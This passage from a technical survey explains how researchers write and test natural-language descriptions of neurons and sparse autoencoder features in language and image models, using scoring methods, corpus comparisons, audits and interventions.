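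Whether a description is written from only the strongest activations or from the whole range can affect its accuracy. The strongest activations of one feature are all about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, but its weaker activations also include "buff" and the television character Buffy. The description from the strongest passages mentions only buffers and has a detection score of 0.74, while the description from the whole range includes the other words and scores 0.93.

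The other feature responds to food, often leftovers. This is obvious from the passages that activate it most strongly, and the description based on them has a detection score of 0.89. Given passages from the whole activation range, the model missed the theme and wrote about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. That description scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Weaker activations can therefore broaden a description that is too narrow, but they can also obscure a clear pattern. Since scoring takes little compute, a researcher could write one description from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores higher on separate passages.

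Most of the other settings made little difference:

- Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 passages did no better than 40.
- Leaving out the activation strengths lowered it by only 0.01. This suggests that strengths add little once the active tokens are marked, although SASC's prompt has neither.
- Asking the model to reason step by step before answering didn't help.

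As a describing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter model did worse. On 100 features that people also described, the human descriptions had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.76, but they scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 compared with 0.29.

### How much depends on the unit

The choice of unit mattered far more than any prompt setting. In Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the 131,000 features but only 0.62 for neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted just the 32 most active neurons at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.81 for features and 0.55 for neurons. Features from a sparse autoencoder with random weights also scored 0.55, so these neurons were about as hard to describe as random directions.

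Scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that, so the decline with depth that the earlier SASC and OpenAI surveys found doesn't hold for every kind of unit and method.

Many descriptions can be weak even when the average score is good. Paulo and colleagues print a small sample of descriptions that they did not select for quality. One feature at layer 5 is described as "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" and has a detection score of 0.95. Another, at layer 0, has a description that begins with proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", and it scores 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. SASC gives a similar description for BERT, "people, places, or things", but the layer 0 feature has low scores that show its description is weak.

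A description that seems fine can score well on one measure and poorly on another. One feature is described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The description's fuzzing score is 0.97, because a model can easily tell marked links from other marked text. Its simulation score is only 0.19, because the simulator has to predict which parts of each link activate the feature, and the description leaves out that detail.

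Unlike a neuron in the language model, a sparse autoencoder's feature may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run. The researchers traced this to one dominant direction in the activations, which each run had split up differently. When they removed that direction from the activations before training, most of the important features recurred. Even an accurate description of an unstable feature may therefore reflect one training run more than the language model.

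### Training models to write descriptions

The research organisation Transluce went back to neurons and tried to improve the describing model instead. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like SASC, their method writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Then it goes a step further and trains a model on the winners:

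1. GPT-4o-mini writes 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, from varying sets of 10 to 20 top-activating passages.
2. A simulator scores the descriptions on other passages, and the researchers keep the best one for each neuron.
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o-mini to write that best description directly from the passages.
4. The fine-tuned model writes 25 descriptions for every neuron in Llama, and the simulator again picks the best.

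The simulator is a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, because using a large general-purpose model for so many candidates would have cost too much. Choi and colleagues later trained a describing model of the same size on descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the finished database. It achieved higher simulation scores than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

One neuron in the last layer shows why Choi and colleagues generated so many candidate descriptions. Its top passages are in English, Russian and Italian and share no subject. Four of the five printed candidates score 0.28 or less, including one about technical information and another about stability and reliability. The fifth, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scores 0.86. A single attempt would most likely have produced a wrong description. They found that the best score rises so regularly with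 the number of candidates that they could predict the benefit of generating more.

They also described each neuron's most negative activations, which SASC does not use. These are sometimes related to the positive ones. For example, one neuron activates most positively on phrases such as "Eastern" and "east coast", and most negatively on phrases such as "Pacific North West" and "Puget Sound". The neuron seems to distinguish east from west, but its highest activations alone would suggest that it is about the east.

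The automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the researchers' handwritten ones. This comparison has the same bias as the one on BERT, because each automated description is the one that scored highest with a simulator out of 25 candidates. Scoring on new passages would remove some of the luck in the selection, but would still favor phrases that suit this particular simulator.

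The result also seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found neurons in a model of the same family almost impossible to describe. A better describing model may partly explain the difference, but the tests were also very different. Choi and colleagues scored candidates on the 20 passages with the strongest activations and five random ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues used activating passages of every strength. A neuron can have a clear theme in its top 20 passages and none in the thousands below them. Choi and colleagues report cases in which the model's behaviour depended on weaker activations that their descriptions might not cover.

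The projects also differ in cost. Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million features, which is about 230 times cheaper per description, but their pipeline writes only one description per feature and the estimate excludes scoring.

### Practice in 2026

Work from 2026 still mostly starts with the strongest activations, but researchers now commonly test the description on passages the describing model hasn't seen, including some with weaker activations. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, lists a fuzzing score computed partly on activating passages from different levels of the activation range. In passages that don't activate the feature, the test marks random tokens at the same rate as in activating ones, so the number of marks doesn't reveal the answer.

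In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a test of this kind to find out whether a network can be built with neurons that are easier to describe. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer, and only the eight most active at each token can pass on a value. GPT-4o-mini read the top-activating passages for 100 randomly chosen neurons and described each neuron. It then used each description to sort 20 held-out passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not.

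| Model | Accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Ordinary model with equally wide layers | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Ordinary model with equally good predictions | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Smallest ordinary model | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The describing model and the procedure were the same in every row, so the difference must come from the neurons. One neuron in the sparse model responds to verbs of planning such as "brainstorm", and another to loud noises. The low scores for the ordinary models are consistent with what Paulo and colleagues found for neurons in much larger models.

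The test is still fairly easy. Korznikov and colleagues sampled the activating passages in proportion to activation strength, so a passage with an activation of 10 was ten times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 1. Half of the test passages activate the neuron, a far larger share than in ordinary text. Children's stories also cover few subjects, so a neuron has fewer chances to respond to something unexpected.

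*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) extends OpenAI's revision step into a loop. An agent proposes competing descriptions, writes prompts meant to distinguish them, and refines the descriptions based on the results. For features and neurons from several models, this produced better descriptions than writing them in one attempt.

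*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language. The resulting descriptions are about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. Consistency would have helped with BERT's sports-team factor, which SASC described in different words from layer to layer. The fixed form also makes it possible to measure how complex the features are at each layer, which is difficult with free text. Atkinson and Feucht point out that many of the best-scoring free-text descriptions are extremely vague.

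### Describing a feature without its examples

All the methods described so far infer a description from text that activates the unit. A newer approach trains a language model to describe its own internal features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of example descriptions, and the models could then describe features that were not among the examples. The researchers attribute part of this ability to the models' access to their own internals.

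Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. Their system takes a feature's direction, called its decoder direction, and inserts it into a language model while the model reads a fixed prompt asking for a description. At one layer, the vector h for each token in part of the prompt becomes

h′ = h + α n v

where v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors h at that point, and α sets how strong the insertion is. The later layers process the altered vectors, and the model writes a description. It sees no text that activates the feature.

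A model does this unreliably without training for it, so Meng and colleagues fine-tune the layers after the insertion point. They train on between 12,000 and 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, using a language model to keep only descriptions that are specific and fit a coherent pattern in the top-activating text. After training, describing a new feature takes one short prompt and doesn't require running a corpus through the network to collect passages.

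Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each new description of a feature agreed with the example-based one on Neuronpedia, using features that were not in the training set. The table gives the percentage that agreed after training on 12,000 examples, for one early and one late layer of each of three Gemma 3 models. The stricter test set contains only features whose Neuronpedia descriptions passed a tougher filter.

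| Model size (parameters) | Layer | Standard test set | Stricter test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| 1 billion | 22 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 4 billion | 9 | 32.9 | 35.2 |
| 4 billion | 29 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 27 billion | 16 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| 27 billion | 53 | 24.5 | 20.2 |

Larger models do much better, and more training data helps a little. With 48,000 examples, agreement at layer 16 of the largest model reaches 52.3 per cent on the standard set and 56.1 per cent on the stricter one. The autoencoder's training gives priority to features at the beginning of the dictionary, and agreement on a separate set of 200 of these is 80.5 per cent.

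Agreement falls with depth, but this may have little to do with the features themselves. When the direction is inserted at a late layer, few layers remain to turn it into words, and training adjusts only those layers.

Even in the best case, the two descriptions disagree for nearly half of the features in the larger test sets. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because the Neuronpedia descriptions are themselves inferred from top-activating text. When the two differ, either could be wrong. Using both to sort the same held-out passages would show which better predicts the feature's activity.

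The method also depends indirectly on top-activating text, because the model learns what a description looks like from phrases that other models wrote after reading top-activating passages. If those phrases are consistently too narrow, the new ones are likely to be too narrow as well. The filter also removes features whose top passages have no coherent pattern, so the agreement figures apply to features that were already easy to describe. Polysemantic features are probably rare among them.

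Some experiments suggest that the model uses the direction itself. When Meng and colleagues inserted several directions together, the description combined their meanings, and when they reversed a direction, the meaning changed accordingly. They could also use the largest model to describe features from the two smaller ones, after fitting a linear map from each smaller model's vectors to the largest model's. Fitting each map required only ordinary text processed by both models, and no further descriptions.

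## Tests on text beyond the strongest activations

A description usually comes from a short list of passages in one corpus. A simple way to check it is to run the same unit over a different corpus and compare the new list with the first. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, reading the lists themselves. They found that the theme of a unit's top sentences often changed completely from one corpus to the next.

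### One neuron, three themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and researchers often use the last layer's vector for this marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Each of the vector's 768 numbers counts as a neuron here.

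The table shows the top sentences for neuron 221 in three of the corpora.

| Corpus | Theme of the top sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | the meaning of a song | what Eric Clapton's "Angel" is about |
| Wikipedia passages | historical events, with a date at the start | an RAF pilot rams a German bomber on 15 September 1940 |
| Online novels | a character takes out an object | a man takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat |

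A researcher who had only the Quora questions would conclude that the neuron responds to questions about songs and would find nothing in the list to contradict that.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw, without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Some of the top-activating sets came from *random directions*, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers.

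| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both saw a pattern (per cent) | Annotators disagreed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| the top for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| a random draw | 29 | 14 | 38 |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

The result for random directions is more worrying, because their top sentences were as coherent as those of the neurons even though nothing in BERT's training singled these directions out. A coherent list is therefore poor evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the network.

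It isn't clear how far this applies to sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues found that trained features scored far better than features from an autoencoder with random weights. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four evaluation metrics. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because different parts of an autoencoder can be randomized.

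### Why the theme changes

Of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest, the most straightforward is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector. The corpora therefore occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction will differ from corpus to corpus.

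Merging the corpora would not solve this, so it is better to rank each corpus separately and compare the lists. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all the top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other, so a merged list would show only one of the two themes.

This explains why the themes differ, but not why there are themes at all. The proposed reason is that BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar content. Suppose the sentence furthest in some direction is about the meaning of a song. Other sentences about songs lie close to it, so they are also far along in that direction, and the top ten will mostly be about songs even if the direction has nothing to do with them.

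To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten form a single cluster, the two groups of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sentence sets in which annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 for the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But both values are low, so the test supports this cause without showing how much of the effect it explains.

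The remaining cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

Some neurons do track the same thing across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily through all five groups for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It did so in the same direction in all four corpora for about 1.6 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce across four corpora. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that".

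A list of top sentences would probably not reveal these general relationships. Every sentence has many properties, and if a direction tracks ten concepts, each of the top ten sentences could represent a different one.

Unusual sentences also take up much of the lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the 1 per cent of questions with the most distant vectors fill 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions, and even when they removed the most distant 10 per cent.

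The study uses fewer than 100 annotated sets and, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7, covers only whole-sentence vectors from BERT's last layer. Modules that average over tokens, as SASC's do, may behave differently. SASC's descriptions of BERT all come from one corpus, so they cannot be used to check this.

### An audit of OpenAI's best descriptions

A more direct test is to look for text on which a finished description fails. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It counted about 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8 (OpenAI reported just over 1,000). The researchers randomly selected 300 of these and built two sets of sentences for each.

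In the precision test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The test then checked whether the neuron activated on any token of the word or phrase. In the recall test, a search of a large corpus found words on which the neuron activates, and GPT-3.5 judged which of these fit the description.

In one of the printed prompts for the recall test, the description is "color-related words", and the list of 20 words includes "green", "silver", "phoenix", "north", "hawaii", "narrow" and "grandchildren". GPT-3.5 picked out five colours. If the whole list came from one neuron, the description covers a quarter of it. Several of the other words look like parts of place names.

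The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Over the 300 neurons, the averages were 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1 score. When they paired descriptions with random neurons, the F1 score was 0.00. The descriptions are therefore informative, but about a third of the text that fits them doesn't activate the neuron, and they cover only half of the text that does.

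The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually weaker than one over the full range. Simulation scores may still distinguish good descriptions from very bad ones, but they didn't identify the most accurate of these 300, partly because ten passages rarely include the text on which a description fails.

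The audit also tests a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI took a score above 0.8 to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, whereas the audit counts any activation above zero. Some of the text that the description misses may therefore activate the neuron only weakly. The zero threshold does less to explain low precision, since a neuron for days of the week should respond at least weakly to "Thursday".

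### Combining neurons with similar descriptions

Many neurons in the same layer have similar descriptions, so a group of them might match a description better than any single neuron. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a fitted weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. The table shows the average F1 score.

| Neurons in the probe | Chosen for similar descriptions | Chosen at random |
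|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Groups of neurons match better, but their advantage over random neurons shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04. A fitted probe can evidently extract most concepts from any 16 neurons in a layer, so information about a concept must be spread widely. The paper's own explanation for the shrinking gap is that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones.

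### A neuron for days of the week

The printed examples for the description "days of the week" include a correct prediction and an error of each kind.

| Text | Fits the description | Activates the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| I have a music class every Wednesday evening | yes | yes |
| Thursday is usually reserved for grocery … | yes | no |
| Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence … | no | yes |

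The researchers found that the neuron also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that its failures involved days that did not follow "on". The first two rows alone might instead suggest that the neuron prefers some days to others.

In ordinary text a day of the week often follows "on", so most of the neuron's top passages probably contained both. GPT-4 named the day, which looks like a topic, and left out the preposition. The preposition doesn't fully explain the neuron's response either, because "Wednesday" follows "every" in the table. Comparing "on Thursday", "Thursday is", "on Google" and "Google is" would show how much the day and the preposition each contribute.

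Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. A word either has a certain prefix or it doesn't, so a description of this kind is less likely to cover too much.

### Opposites and unrelated themes

To find out what the descriptions miss, the researchers read 100 that had recall errors. For at least six, the neuron also activated on the opposite of what the description names. One description mentions the word "below", but the neuron activates on "above" too.

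They tested one such case more carefully. GPT-4 had described the neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective, in which the pandemic had either a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The activations on the two adjectives had similar distributions. A description such as "the size of a change" would have been more accurate, and the paired sentences show this far more clearly than random text could.

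In most of the recall errors, however, the neuron activated on text that was unrelated to the description but had a coherent theme of its own. These neurons appear to be polysemantic, with descriptions that cover only one of their themes.

### Wording that leaves the prediction open

The paper also argues that natural language is a poor medium for descriptions, even when they are accurate. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One refers to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza, or both.

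Another common form of description names a general concept and then narrows it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether this predicts a response to question marks. Suppose the neuron responds only to periods, and the test text contains equal numbers of periods, question marks and exclamation marks. If "specifically periods" means "only periods", then only the periods fit the description and its precision is 1. If all three marks fit, its precision is 0.33.

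People in conversation can resolve such doubts by asking each other what they meant, but readers of a stored description cannot. The paper therefore suggests using a formal language, such as a programming language, whose expressions have exact meanings. A formal language would suit descriptions of prefixes and punctuation, but a program that recognises bereavement is much harder to write. The structured descriptions of Boggust and colleagues are a compromise between natural and formal language.

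The low precision and recall mostly don't result from vague wording, because the researchers excluded ambiguous sentences before computing them. In practice, a reader who is given a vague description also has to deal with the ambiguous sentences.

Descriptions can also be vague because a language model names a topic when the top-activating text shares a single word. Meng and colleagues examined a feature that is consistently most active on the token "forever". Neuronpedia describes it, based on the top-activating text, as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", which would also cover "permanent" and "everlasting". Another feature is most active on "lively", in passages about debates, music and places, and Neuronpedia describes it as "energetic social activities and atmospheres". Running a few synonyms through the network would show whether these features respond to a meaning or only to a word.

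### Asking people about the whole activation range

Human ratings have the same weakness as simulation scores if the raters see only the strongest activations. In most earlier crowdsourced studies, people looked at a neuron's top-activating images and judged how well the description matched them, so they could not notice images that fit the description but did not activate the neuron.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a study that covers all levels of activation. The study uses neurons from image models, but its design would work for text. Raters see a description and 15 images and select the images that contain the described concept. The score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Correlation is one of the measures that passed both sanity checks described earlier.

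Having three people label every image in the dataset would be too expensive, at about $600 per description. Labelling a small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples.

The solution is *importance sampling*, which selects the most informative images more often and then corrects for the selection. An image-and-text model called SigLIP first estimates which images contain the concept. The researchers then choose image i with a probability qᵢ that is roughly proportional to |aᵢsᵢ|, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and sᵢ is SigLIP's estimate, both expressed in standard deviations from the mean. With cᵢ for the raters' answer on the same scale, the estimated correlation is

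r ≈ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) aᵢcᵢ

where n is the number of images in the sample and pᵢ is the probability of choosing the image in a plain random draw. An image that is 50 times as likely to be in the sample as in a plain draw therefore counts for a fiftieth as much. This gave about the same accuracy as random sampling with a thirtieth of the images.

Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with nine raters per image, about 13 per cent of the answers were wrong. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, a rater who checked all 1,000 would wrongly select about 130. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1 per cent, two raters who both select an image raise the probability to only 31 per cent, while a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. In another version, SigLIP supplies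 a separate prior for each image, which reduces the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

The main study used two raters for each of 90 images, which cost $0.72 per description. Testing five methods on 100 neurons from each of two models cost $720 in total. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000.

The table shows the average correlation. The columns for the two models use the fixed prior of 1 per cent, and the last column also includes the results with SigLIP's priors.

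| Method | Source of the description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | the listed concept that best predicts activations of all strengths | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matching by an image-and-text model | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | a language-model agent that runs its own tests | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
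| Describe-and-Dissect | language models that summarise the top images | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations ranked first even though it was limited to a fixed list of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to its use of the whole activation range. The two methods based on language models sometimes produced very accurate descriptions, but these were often too specific to cover weaker activations, and their quality varied more from neuron to neuron.

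Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the overall column suggests. The method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so SigLIP's priors could favour it. With the fixed prior, it leads the second-best method by only about 1.2 standard errors in each model, if the errors are independent. The raters were also not experts, which may favour simple descriptions. The researchers expect language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because the strongest activations represent those features more fully.

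Even the best method leaves most of the variation in a typical neuron's activations unexplained, although rating errors probably lower the correlations somewhat.

### More than one theme per unit

A single concept can't describe a polysemantic neuron, so several methods for image models allow combinations. Some use descriptions such as "cat OR dog", while Linear Explanations can give each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Oikarinen and colleagues compared short and long descriptions using SigLIP instead of human raters, again scoring them by correlation.

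| Method and model | One concept | Several concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations with class labels, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Linear Explanations with class labels, ViT-B-16 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Linear Explanations with SigLIP labels, ViT-B-16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| INVERT, ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| INVERT, ViT-B-16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The gain in the first row is large, but those descriptions contain more than four concepts on average. The descriptions in the second row average two concepts and gain 0.05. Longer descriptions are not always better, since INVERT's combinations did worse than its single concepts on ViT-B-16.

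Another approach, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides the activation range into five parts and describes each separately. It scored only 0.15 on ResNet-50, even with 15 concepts, and 0.06 on ViT-B-16. The scores may be low mainly because the method takes its concepts from a dataset that lacks many of the categories these models learn, such as animal species, and because it was designed for activations spread over an image rather than a single number.

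In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replace the single phrase with a structured description made up of components, so a feature with two themes can have a component for each. They also refine descriptions step by step in a branching search. They report that both changes improve the descriptions.

### Looking for counterexamples

Instead of random sentences, Ma and colleagues also test descriptions on *close negatives*, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. For example, the earlier feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the sentence "the bus stop is closed" would count against the description "the word stop". Using close negatives, they found that existing methods tended to produce descriptions that were too broad.

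A language model can also design the tests. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with an agent called SAGE. Like Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, SAGE tests competing descriptions of a sparse autoencoder feature and revises them according to the activations, so it can choose its next test based on the result of the last one. For the days-of-the-week neuron, a failure on "Thursday is" could lead to a test of "on Thursday".

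Counterexamples are especially useful when a description makes an ambitious claim, such as that a feature represents reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, but a feature found this way may respond to a word that often accompanies reasoning, such as "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis suggesting that sparse autoencoders may favour stable cues of this kind over the more varied content of reasoning. The paper also inserts tokens into text to test whether those tokens are enough to activate a feature, and uses a language model to help search for counterexamples.

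More testing doesn't guarantee a better description. MAIA can generate and edit images to test candidate descriptions, yet it did no better in the crowdsourced study than a method that picks a class label. It was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 of ViT-B-16.

The feature itself may limit how good a description can be. The post *automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of descriptions from EleutherAI's software for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2. Of these descriptions, 19 (38 per cent) failed in an identifiable way. The team then built agents to describe features and found what it calls weak evidence of a ceiling on quality, which it suspects may come from the features rather than the method. Some features are polysemantic, and an autoencoder can also split one concept across several features. Having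 the describing model run more tests would not fix either problem.

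## Tests that change the unit inside the model

A unit can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Suppose a neuron activates on every year in a text, but later layers don't use its output when the model predicts which year comes next. The description "years" would be right about what activates the neuron, but it wouldn't help explain how the model handles dates.

Neither top-activating text nor scores that only compare text with activations can show whether the model uses a unit. To find out, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and check whether the output changes.

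### Swapping in a value from another prompt

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does this with an *interchange intervention*, which gives a neuron the value it had on a different input. The paper illustrates it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
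2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
3. Read the answer.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer changes to 2001. Any other answer, including 2024, means the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task. The same procedure works for a group of neurons, with all their values replaced at once.

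In an interchange intervention, the replacement value comes from a real input. Fixing a neuron at zero or at an extreme value could put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the output might change for that reason alone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use interchange interventions partly to avoid this problem in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models.

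The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of prompt pairs for which the intervention produces the expected answer. The model has to perform the task perfectly without the intervention, since otherwise a wrong answer could be the model's ordinary error. Success on one task is strong evidence that the model uses the neurons, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it may use them for something else.

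### Twelve tasks for six concepts

The researchers applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27 per cent of the total, and designed two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of descriptions (per cent) | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13 | convert miles to kilometres | say which of two years is later |
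| Verbs | 9 | put a verb into the past tense | tell verbs that take an object from those that don't |
| Locations | 4 | name a country's capital | name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1 | choose "he" or "she" | name the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3 | choose a verb's tense | name the next day |
| Plural endings | 0.1 | match a verb to its subject | match a pronoun to its noun |

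Each task used a template filled with at least 30 different words to make 256 random pairs of prompts. The test replaced activations at the word that expresses the concept, such as the number of miles, in the first 24 layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

They ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the activations of the top 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in each ranking. One ranking used GPT-4's confidence that the concept describes the neuron, and another was random. The third, *token correlation*, placed neurons higher if they had high activations on words for the concept and low activations on other words in the test prompts.

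Neurons chosen by description did about as well as randomly chosen ones on all tasks except numbers, where they did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by token correlation. Changing a single neuron was not enough to change the model's behaviour as expected on any task tested.

### Why the descriptions did so badly

Token correlation succeeded even though it, too, measures only what neurons respond to. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of changing the whole layer. What neurons respond to is therefore related to some extent to how the model uses them, at least in large groups of neurons. The descriptions seem to have lost information that was present in the activations, which fits their low precision and recall. However, token correlation had the advantage of using activations on the test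 prompts themselves.

Rare concepts were also at a disadvantage. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, so even the smallest selection contains 64 neurons. If descriptions of each concept were spread evenly over the layers, each layer would have only about 19 for time and about six for plural endings. Most of the selected neurons would then have descriptions of something else, and a result close to random would be likely even if every description were correct. This doesn't explain the failures on verbs and locations, which have enough descriptions to fill the smallest selection.

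Another possible explanation is that a single neuron is the wrong unit. GPT-2 XL may spread the information about a year over hundreds of neurons. If so, replacing one neuron's value leaves the others at their values for 2023, and the answer remains 2024 even if the description is right and the model uses the neuron. The test also counts partial effects as failures, such as a replacement that raises the probability of 2001 from 1 to 10 per cent.

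The paper concludes that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects. Its results are good evidence against using these descriptions to pick neurons to change. They are much weaker evidence against describing units from their top-activating text in general, because the method might work better on a more suitable unit.

The evidence is mixed for the obvious candidates, sparse autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues used interchange interventions on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and found that these features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors. The best method, distributed alignment search, is supervised. It learns where a concept is from examples chosen for that concept. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports a similar problem in a small artificial setting, where features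 had clear meanings but changing them didn't have the intended effects.

### Descriptions based on the output

A description can also use how a unit affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The two observations together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

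They compare the usual descriptions from top-activating text with two output-based methods. The first, *VocabProj*, computes

w = W LayerNorm(v)

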